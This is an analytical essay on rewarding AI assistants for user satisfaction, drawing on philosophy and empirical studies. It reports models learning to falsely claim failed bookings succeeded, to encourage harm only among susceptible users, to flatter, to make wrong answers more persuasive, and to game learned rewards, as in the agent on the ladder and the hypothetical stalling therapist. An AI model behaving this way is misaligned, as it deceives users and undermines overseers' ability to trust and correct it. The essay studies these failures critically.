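This condition would be useful to a developer. Suppose writers rate comments a point higher when the page plays soft music. The extra point reflects their enjoyment of the music, not the comments, so the developer should subtract it. Ratings don't show what writers were enjoying, but the developer can estimate the music's effect by sending the same comments with and without it.

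The condition is much less effective at ruling out flattery, because the writer enjoys the flattering text itself. She reads the sentences, understands them and likes them. Grant presents the condition as necessary, not sufficient, so he can still deny that the flattery has merit, but only by relying on his requirement that the writer appreciate something good in the text.

If the condition excluded praise because the writer's pleasure is not in the text itself, it would also exclude much of the best advice she gets. A critic of flattery might suggest that she is enjoying her novel, which the reply calls a masterpiece, or the assistant's admiration, which may not exist. The reply would then only cause her pleasure, as the drug does. But when a candid comment shows her how to fix the middle third, she is probably pleased about the novel too, and not about the comment's wording.

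### Why someone who wants pleasure should avoid overvaluing

Even if the developer can say what an informed user knows, she still has to explain why anyone should want to be one. Hedonists face the same difficulty with the reader who would enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* less if he read it accurately. Shelley developed this difficulty into an argument against them in 2011.

The writer can undervalue one reply and overvalue another. She skims the candid comments and gets 3 points of pleasure from them, but would get 8 if she read them carefully. The praise gives her 8 points, which would fall to 2 if she checked it. If her reasons come from pleasure, she has a reason worth 5 points to reread the comments and a reason worth 6 points not to check the praise. An assistant that maximised her pleasure would remind her to reread the criticism and would change the subject whenever she began to question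 a compliment.

Hedonism therefore makes her mistake about the praise look like good luck. In van der Berg's summary, the argument applies even to Hume's ideal judges, who never overvalue a mediocre novel and so miss pleasures that less discerning readers get from it. Shelley concludes that the hedonist "has one mechanism for explaining value and another for explaining mistaken value-attributions", and that when one works the other doesn't.

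Alan Goldman considered and rejected a short version of this objection some years before Shelley developed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a 2024 reply by Nguyen and Strohl on the hedonist's behalf. It lists their paper among recent attempts to explain aesthetic value by a non-aesthetic value, which is hedonism's general strategy.

A developer with hedonist sympathies could say that overvaluing a draft usually leads to less pleasure overall. If the writer believes the praise, she may send out a weak draft and get 30 rejections. That gives her a reason to check compliments she would eventually see through, but not those that would never cause her trouble.

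The developer could also say that informed pleasure determines how good the comments are, but not what the writer has reason to do. This is consistent, but it gives up much of what made the view attractive. Hedonism seemed to explain why people seek out beautiful things: they want the pleasure. The developer likewise began from the idea that users come to an assistant for the experiences it gives them. If a user may have no reason to want the experience that sets the standard, the developer needs some other explanation of why that experience should determine the reward.

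### The experience machine

Van der Berg describes the argument about the pill as closely related to Nozick's experience machine, which Goldman used to limit his own theory to art. In 1974, Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she was really floating in a tank. She could choose her experiences in advance, and once inside she would believe they were real. Nozick, like Goldman after him, thought we would have good reasons not to plug in.

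An assistant could do something similar without a tank. Suppose it handles the writer's email and sends her 40 admiring letters from readers it has invented. She treasures the letters and never discovers the truth. In another version of her life, 40 real people read the novel and send her the same letters. If her experience is the same in both lives, a reward that depends only on experience is the same too, even though nearly every writer would rather have real readers.

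This case is harder for the developer than ordinary flattery because the writer is never disappointed. When the assistant praises a weak draft, the developer can often subtract the later disappointment from the pleasure of the praise. The informed-experience condition would still count against the letters, but the developer would have to explain why an experience the writer never has matters more than the pleasure she had.

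If it is reasonable to refuse the machine, something other than experience matters to how well a person's life goes. The claim that an assistant benefits its users only by giving them experiences would then be false. But it is hard to establish that refusing is reasonable. People may refuse because they suspect the machine would break down, because they have children to look after, or because they are attached to the life they already have. Nozick asked his readers to set some of these worries aside, but we can't be sure that they do. A hedonist can also say that people who refuse are making a mistake.

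The thought experiment also leaves open what matters besides experience. The writer might want contact with real people, an achievement of her own or just the truth, and each would call for a different reward. It does not show that experience is never enough, either. Someone who asks an assistant for a joke may want only to be amused, and then another joke that amuses them as much is just as good.

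Perhaps some of the best experiences are hard to fake because they come only to people who are trying to do something other than have them. Lopes argues that this is true of some aesthetic pleasures. Van der Berg gives the example of a drummer in a drum circle who finds his groove, turns his attention to how good it feels, and loses both the rhythm and the pleasure. The writer's delight in solving a problem with her plot is probably like this, since she has to care about the plot to feel it. But that delight depends on what she is trying to do and on whether she *thinks* she has succeeded, so she could feel it even if the assistant had merely convinced her that a broken plot now worked.

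### Rewarding machines for human happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) once proposed a reward of the kind these arguments are about. He was considering how to make machines safe when they are far more intelligent than people. He did not trust fixed laws, such as those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted machines to care about people instead.

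Under the plan, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced what a machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, and developers could add measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. Hibbard also suggested rewarding a machine when people wanted its company, so that it would try to attract them without forcing itself on them. This is similar to rewarding an assistant when its users come back.

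He immediately saw the danger that a machine maximising *average* happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. If three people have happiness levels of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, but it rises to 8.5 if the least happy person dies. He recommended a mother's love for her children as a better model, because she values each child and puts her effort where it is needed.

Eleven years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) withdrew the plan and acknowledged that the machine would maximise its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. This applied even to a later version of the plan, in which the machine was to value people's "long-term life satisfaction". His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the example of a machine that is rewarded for work that helps a person, then performs brain surgery on him so that it keeps getting the reward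 whether or not it helps him.

Hibbard had also faced the criticism that his design would lead a machine to fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He rejected this prediction, and after admitting the error about modifying people he called it moot. The two predictions pose different problems for someone who thinks only experience matters. She can call the tiny faces a failure because nobody would be happy, even if a detector registered them as happiness. But the surgery really does leave the patient satisfied, and the detector's reading is correct, so she has to call the operation a success.

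In the 2015 book, Hibbard proposed to score the future by the values people have before the machine can change them. Let U_now(F) be the value a person today gives to a possible future F, and U_later(F) the value he will give it once he lives in it. Surgery can raise U_later(F) by changing the person, but it can't affect U_now(F). Suppose a future in which the machine helps him scores 0.7 on both measures, and a future with the surgery scores 1.0 on U_later and 0.1 on U_now. A machine that maximises U_later will choose the surgery, whereas one that maximises U_now will choose to help him.

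To estimate U_now, the machine would have a detailed model of the person explore a simulation of the future and score it between 0 and 1. The same book describes a man who holds a syringe of an addictive drug and imagines his life as an addict. He knows he would neglect his health, family, friends and work, and because he cares about them now, he puts the syringe down.

The repair depends on an accurate model of the person. It also ties people to their present values even if they would outgrow them for good reasons, a drawback familiar from the work of Carroll and colleagues. Nor does it justify the reward by the experience the machine produces, since the man as he is today gives the surgery a 0.1 even though he can see that he would be contented afterwards. A defender of the experience view could reply that the horror he feels as he explores the simulation is an experience too. But it would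 be strange to let a few minutes of horror outweigh decades of contentment unless he is right to be horrified. If he is right, the surgery must be bad for some reason other than how he feels about it.

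## What happened when systems were trained on users' reactions

Hibbard's machine is hypothetical, but developers have trained language models on real users' hearts, thumbs-up and follow-up messages. Other researchers have trained models with simulated users or paid evaluators, or have compared how people respond to flattering and candid assistants. The results help show whether optimisation finds substitutes for good outputs. Detecting a substitute requires a measure of quality that the reward does not include, as it did with the planted continuity errors.

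### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. Their main model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training. In each round, the assistant held a batch of conversations. Training then made replies like the best-rated ones more likely and those like the worst-rated ones less likely, and the next round started from the updated assistant.

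In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through, and its ratings rose. In another setting, users were considering whether to start a harmful habit such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues concede that this part of the design is unrealistic. The assistant also learned to endorse political opinions, however extreme, and to encourage harmful plans when users hoped for encouragement.

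Many real people would not reward an assistant for encouraging a plan they know is harmful, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The assistant saw some background about each user, and it learned to encourage harm among the 2% while giving everyone else sensible advice. A developer could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 conversations would have about a 36% chance of including no susceptible users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

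Standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original model, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ.

Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour, which in some runs made up 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, so the assistant looked safer than it was. Before each round of training, they also had another model remove conversations it classified as harmful, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about the error and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which was harder for the filtering model to detect as harmful.

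A developer who trusted the assistant's explanations of its replies would probably have found nothing wrong. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented harmful replies as good for the user. This text may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

The simulated users had no experiences, so these results only show the effects of training on a flawed signal, and the flaws came from the researchers' prompts. Williams and colleagues answer that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users react as the simulated ones did. They also found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But the simulations don't measure how common susceptible users are.

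### People checking answers against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people. In a reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests.

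Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after training, using three rewards. For the reading task, they used two reward models. One predicted evaluators' verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other predicted which replies people would prefer on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the students, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

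| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. The evaluators had only two answers to choose from, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance.

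The evaluators were careful. In the reading task they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 before training. After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its fabricated evidence more persuasive. The wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote.

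The reward probably caused the problem, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the outputs became more correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

The evaluators in this study were trying to find the right answer and approved of wrong ones by mistake, not because they preferred flattery to the truth. The official answers to the reading questions also came from people, with three to five readers per question and no time limit. The experiment therefore compares hurried with unhurried judgement, and a developer who counts only informed experience could cite it to support that restriction.

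### Hearts and thumbs in live products

Users of Meta's AI assistant can leave a heart on a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who left more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in the second week. If the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher.

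The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model. All three were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

The replies became more cheerful. Too much optimisation for hearts also made the model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues had noticed that users often leave a heart as they end a conversation on a warm note. This probably explains the repeated lines, since adding a goodbye can attract hearts without giving the user anything better.

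The models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Helpfulness fell further with the larger weight on hearts, while safety fell by a similar amount with both weights. The scores came from reward models trained on annotators' judgements, so they are independent of hearts but still only predictions. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that training for hearts maintained helpfulness and safety, which doesn't fit these scores well. They also report that hearts generally went together with helpfulness but tended to conflict with safety. For example, users rarely react well to a refusal, even when the assistant is right to refuse.

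Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of replies, so the reward model learned what pleases them from a very small and unusual part of their conversations. At that rate, a 28% increase in hearts means about 13 per 10,000 replies instead of 10.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw the update three days after finishing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

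OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. People who enjoy flattery will reward it both in training and in a trial, so the users' response was not independent evidence.

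In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to give more weight to what its expert testers noticed. It also said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when user metrics looked good.

This incident is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. It called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. It also partly defended the new signal, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

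### How agreement affects judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how agreement affects the people who receive it. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writers to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so newer systems may behave differently.

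Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Each person received replies that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour in a conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where online readers had found them at fault. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the effect of endorsement, in points on seven-point scales.

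| Measure | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Live chat, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the endorsing replies higher even though those replies left them less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The differences in ratings are fairly small, but if they are consistent, training that favours higher-rated replies will still favour endorsement.

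Friendly wording does not seem to explain the effect on judgement. In one experiment, researchers varied tone separately from content, and a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI system rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

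These experiments had no neutral replies, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves, not only from endorsement making them surer. In the live chats, there was no independent judgment of who was at fault, so participants who came away more confident may sometimes have been right. The measures of repair also cover only what people intended to do, not whether they did it.

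*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers similar evidence. Ordinary chats with an AI system reduced polarisation compared with no chat, while more sycophantic chats had no significant effect. If candid discussion moves people towards the middle, a user who gets agreement instead may miss that benefit without noticing.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) shows that people can recognise strong flattery when researchers ask about it. Participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But flattery is harder to notice when nobody asks about it and the reply seems fair. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

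### A more accurate assistant with lower ratings

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They ran it with instructions to put accuracy first, to support the user gently, or to agree above all, and also without any of these instructions. They measured its sycophancy on published benchmarks and then had people use it.

| Instructions | General knowledge | Accuracy after a user argues back | Told both sides of a dispute they were not at fault | Gain in email quality (0–5 scale) |
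|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% | +0.337 |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.285 |
| Gentle support | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.316 |
| Agreement first | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.239 |

The model did about equally well on general knowledge under all four conditions, but the instructions changed how readily it gave up a correct answer when a user argued for a wrong one. Even without special instructions, the model was quite sycophantic. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, the model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that were not ties.

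In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the version without special instructions averaged 4.41 and 4.26. People also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than each of the others, although it was instructed to be respectful.

The two sycophantic versions did not get significantly higher ratings than the version without special instructions. A developer training on these ratings would have had a reason to avoid the accuracy-first version, but no clear reason to choose the most flattering one. Once an assistant is agreeable enough, making it more agreeable may not raise real users' ratings.

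The second study is closer to the novelist's case. Another 198 people each drafted two emails, got feedback from one version of the assistant, and revised their drafts. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between versions, so sycophantic feedback did no measurable harm on this task. But the study could have missed a real difference, because a complaint about the wrong headphones is much easier to revise than a novel, and another language model graded the emails.

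The results also don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on benchmarks and satisfaction in the policy discussions, so no one rated the assistant for the factual mistakes counted in the benchmarks. They also could not separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* suggests that tone may affect accuracy as well. The study compared models' answers to the same questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion, to distinguish errors caused by the opinion from ordinary mistakes.

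### When user feedback improved the outputs

Users' reactions can also contain information that improves a system. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes training on the follow-up messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Suppose a user asks for a summary in 100 words, gets 300, and writes back "too long". A model given this complaint can usually produce a better answer. The method trains the model to give that kind of answer the first time.

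This training improved results on standard benchmarks of alignment and instruction following without making other abilities worse. It uses no ratings or reward model. The answer changes because the user explains what was wrong with it, which a thumbs-down would not have done. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, the model treats the reaction as evidence about the task. But that evidence can be biased. If the novelist writes back that candid comments were too harsh, the same method could teach an assistant to soften criticism that she needs.

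*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions, with the stated goal of increasing engagement. In week-long tests with real users, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on the paper's measure of breadth and 19.4% on its measure of depth. These gains can't show that users were better off, because engagement was what the developers were trying to raise.

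The characters also followed instructions more often, up from 59.2% to 84.8%, and broke them less often, down from 26.6% to 5.8%. Instruction-following is a more independent measure of quality, and these results show that a product can become more engaging and follow instructions better at the same time. But users' reactions may have contributed little to this improvement. Trained annotators separately tested whether characters followed their instructions and rewrote replies that failed, and annotators' preferences provided the main reward.

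Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy to use as the main training signal. They tried several kinds of reaction but used only two to help select training examples: whether a user would continue the conversation and whether she would leave a thumbs-up. They also filtered their comparisons by length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long or cheerful replies. They describe how to use such reactions effectively in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

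### Bad outputs and bad experiences

Someone who believes that only experience matters can accept most of these results by also counting later experiences. A real traveller would arrive at the airport without a ticket, and flattering advice might end someone's friendship. Cheng and colleagues did not track what happened to participants' friendships, so finding out how often this happens would require longer studies.

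The experiments cannot show whether user experience is the right standard, because the researchers chose measures such as correctness before they began. Wen and colleagues, for example, count a wrong answer as a failure even if the reader never discovers the mistake. The successful cases don't answer this question either, because if users want their instructions followed, better instruction following is an improvement under any standard.

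The political conversations are harder for her. Suppose a man holds a cruel opinion, enjoys the assistant's agreement, and never acts on the opinion or suffers for it. A longer study of him would find only more satisfaction, so anyone who says the assistant failed him is relying on a standard other than experience.

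## When a learned reward treats means as ends

The assistants in those experiments learned from people who approved of bad outputs. A learned reward can also go wrong when people choose sensibly, because they often choose a thing for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes from her choices. She picks vegetables over ice cream, but her choice alone doesn't show why. She may prefer the taste, in which case the assistant should cook vegetables more often. Or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health, in which case a healthier ice cream would suit her better. If the assistant gives vegetables a high reward when she eats them only for her health, it treats a means as an end.

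*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* has a formula that keeps the two apart. The total value of an outcome o is its worth for its own sake, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu jab. Suppose a winter without flu is worth 10 to her, a winter with flu is worth 0, and the jab raises her chance of avoiding flu from 70% to 90%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0 in itself and 10 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 2 as a way to avoid flu. An assistant that recorded only a reward of 2 for being vaccinated would have the right total, but it would keep rewarding jabs even if she became immune and no longer benefited from them. It also couldn't infer that she would welcome anything else that prevented flu.

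### The degree of conflation

Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as a confusion of reward with value, in the technical sense of both words. They say that a proxy reward r̂ *conflates* the two if it is a mixture of them:

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V

Here r is the true reward and V is the value function under the best policy. The weight β on the value function is the *degree of conflation*. It is greater than 0 and at most 1, and when it is 1 the proxy is the value function. The proxy can also be scaled by a positive constant c and shifted by a constant k, since neither changes which policy is best.

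The main example has three states. In the *common state* the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step and moves to the *middle state*, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the *goal*, which gives a reward of M and returns the agent to the common state. A policy is judged by its average reward per step.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.02. An agent that keeps moving spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one in the middle state and one at the goal. The average cycle takes 52 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.37 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to enter the middle state and stay there, which earns −1 at every step.

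If the proxy assigns the middle state 1 instead of −1 and is correct everywhere else, the cycle earns a proxy reward of 21 in 52 steps, or about 0.40 a step, while staying in the middle state earns 1 a step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays in the middle state, where its true reward is −1 a step.

| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
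| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.3 | 1 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.6 | 20 |

The middle state has a high value because an agent that starts there skips an average of 50 steps of waiting, and each step is worth about 0.37 in the long run. Mixing 90% of the true reward with 10% of the value gives 0, 0.93 and 19.96, almost exactly the proxy, so the degree of conflation is only about 0.10.

The same error can be harmless. If ε is 1/15, the cycle takes 17 steps instead of 52 and earns an average proxy reward of 21/17, or about 1.24, per step. Staying earns 1 per step, so the agent keeps cycling as intended. With these rewards, staying earns more only if ε is below 1/19. The harm therefore depends on both the size of the error and how long the agent has to wait before it can reach the goal again.

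Designers who write rewards by hand have also made this mistake. Marklund and colleagues mention a 1998 experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle received a reward for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles around it. Potential-based bonuses would have removed the incentive to circle.

### Three theorems

The theorem about slight conflation applies only to the three-state example. It covers all degrees of conflation at or above a minimum β, which can be any number above zero. If the goal's reward M is large enough for that β and the chance ε of leaving the common state is small enough, every policy that is best by the proxy earns −1 a step, the worst possible result. The proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², so for a β of 0.10, ε is below 0.033 and M is above 900. These limits are stricter than necessary, since the agent already gets stuck with an M of 20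 and an ε of 0.02. But M and ε have to be set according to β. For any fixed M and ε, a small enough degree of conflation does no harm, and in the worked case this is anything below about 0.07.

Another theorem explains how a developer could end up with such a proxy by learning it from choices. It applies to any set of states, under four conditions:

- People judge a short history by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends.
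- The developer fits a reward model that assumes they count only the rewards.
- Each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states, directly or in a chain.
- The developer has unlimited data.

The learned reward is then the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. Both histories in a pair start in the same state, so its reward cancels. The choice depends only on the difference in value between the two end states, which the reward model can represent only in the rewards of those states.

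In the three-state example, the difference in value between stepping into the middle state and staying in the common state is 18.3, so someone comparing the two would choose the middle state with odds of about 86 million to 1. No real dataset could measure odds like that, so the exact result can't be obtained in practice. But a few choices would suggest that the middle state is much better.

The remaining theorem combines these results. If a developer learns a reward in this way for the three-state example and trains an agent on it, the agent earns −1 a step for every ε between 0 and 1, provided M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). That threshold is only 1.02 when ε is 0.02. An ε of 1/15 no longer prevents this outcome, because staying in the middle state now earns a proxy reward of 16.8 a step, while the cycle earns 2.1. Marklund and colleagues say that longer histories produce a blend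 of reward and value, which also leads to severe misalignment, but their proof covers only single steps.

Marklund and colleagues also warn that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward will hardly ever be an exact mixture of reward and value. This matters little in the three-state example. If a proxy gives 0 to the common state and 20 to the goal, any reward above about 0.39 for the middle state traps the agent, whether or not the proxy is an exact mixture. The strict definition is a bigger problem for applying the result to other environments, because the theorem about slight conflation doesn't cover them. They expect trouble where the best states are hard to revisit, and where other states have high value and are easy to revisit but give rewards well below average. That seems reasonable, but they leave a general proof, and the question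 of how often real tasks are like this, to future work.

### The agent on the ladder

The best-known example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues to train agents on nine games without giving them the score. The agents learned from recordings of an expert player and from a reward model trained on choices between pairs of short clips. In one video, the agent climbs to the top of the ladder and stays there. Marklund and colleagues point out that the predicted reward is high as the agent climbs, and conclude that the reward model credited the ladder with the value of what comes after it. Because the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely, it can keep collecting that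 reward instead of finishing the level, which it can do only once.

This case clearly shows what happens when a means earns reward. It is weaker evidence that human foresight is to blame, because the choices probably came from a program that compared the clips by their game score. There are two reasons to think so. Ibarz and colleagues used such a program in most of their experiments, and the agents that got stuck were trained on the reward model from the best of several runs, while with human labels there seems to have been only one run to choose from. Ibarz and colleagues suggest a different cause: the reward model is imprecise about *when* a reward arrives, and an agent can exploit this.

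Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with human labels fit the theory better. They told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. Dropping the ball was therefore sometimes worthwhile, because it gave the agent an easy hit on the restart. Contractors also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created what they call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

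Ibarz and colleagues found lasting failures of this kind only when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. In three of the nine games, including Montezuma's Revenge, these agents scored much worse than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them. While labeling continued, annotators could mark down a useless trick as soon as the agent began to rely on it. Van Roy makes a similar point with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A genie unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether the wish included his food.

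### Learning what people expect as well as what they want

Marking down each trick as it appears leaves the cause in place. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed to change the assumption about how people choose. They score a history that passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on, and ends in s_T, by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

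The last term is the reward the person expects after the history ends. The usual formula then turns the difference between two scores into a probability of choosing one history over the other. The developer fits r and V together and trains the agent on r alone. If a chess player prefers histories in which she captures the queen, V can account for that preference while r still rewards only winning.

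Fitting can separate r from V because some comparisons depend only on r. In the three-state example, suppose one history goes from the common state to the middle state to the goal, and another spends two steps in the middle state before reaching the goal. Both end at the goal, so V cancels. The common state has a reward of 0 and the middle state −1, so the scores differ by 1 and people should choose the first history about 73% of the time. From this the developer learns that the middle state is worse to be in than the common state. If people still choose to enter the middle state in other comparisons, the fit has to attribute those choices to V.

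People's expectations don't have to be correct for the method to recover their reward. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly thinks the robot can leave through a wall and come back in on the opposite side, so she thinks every corner is close to the target. The two make different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. The researchers made the task harder by removing all pairs of histories that ended in the same state. With short histories, the method then needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both histories in a pair ended in the same state, especially if the expected future rewards were large.

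A theorem supports this under certain assumptions. The person's preferences between endless futures must fit some reward function, and she must prefer one short history to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following the first. She must also believe that no short history permanently changes how often the various states occur. Any pair of r and V that fits her choices then contains an r that expresses what she ultimately wants. A lasting cure for an illness doesn't obviously meet the condition about permanent changes, though Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states to the model can handle some cases that violate it.

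The simulation shows that the method works if people choose as the formula describes, but it doesn't show that they do. If people ignore the future, the method still works, because V can be 0 everywhere. It can fail if people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available and are wrong about which one is best. For example, someone who wrongly believes the passage through the wall exists would rate a robot lower for not using it, and the developer would learn a reward function that favors walking into walls.

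### Satisfaction as a means

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often treat this disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on choices between therapy transcripts would probably reward these early successes. But a cured patient stops coming, which ends the reward. The system may therefore get the most reward by helping the patient through one short abstention after another without ever progressing to longer ones. Marklund and colleagues expect a well-meaning company to notice and fix this, but they think another intermediate goal could then cause the same problem.

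Ratings from satisfied users could have the same effect in the novelist's case. Most of her sessions with the assistant are routine drafting, worth 0. After an average of 50 of these, the draft is ready for a final revision session, which is worth −1 because she finds it wearing. Finishing the book is worth 20, and she then starts another. If she rates the revision session 1 because she can feel how close the end is, the numbers match those in the three-state example. An assistant that maximises her ratings would then keep finding chapters to revise, and she would never finish the book.

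She would probably lose patience and lower her ratings, since she liked the revision only because she expected it to end. The lower ratings help if the developer keeps collecting them and updating the reward, but not if the assistant is maximising a fixed prediction of her ratings, learned before she lost patience.

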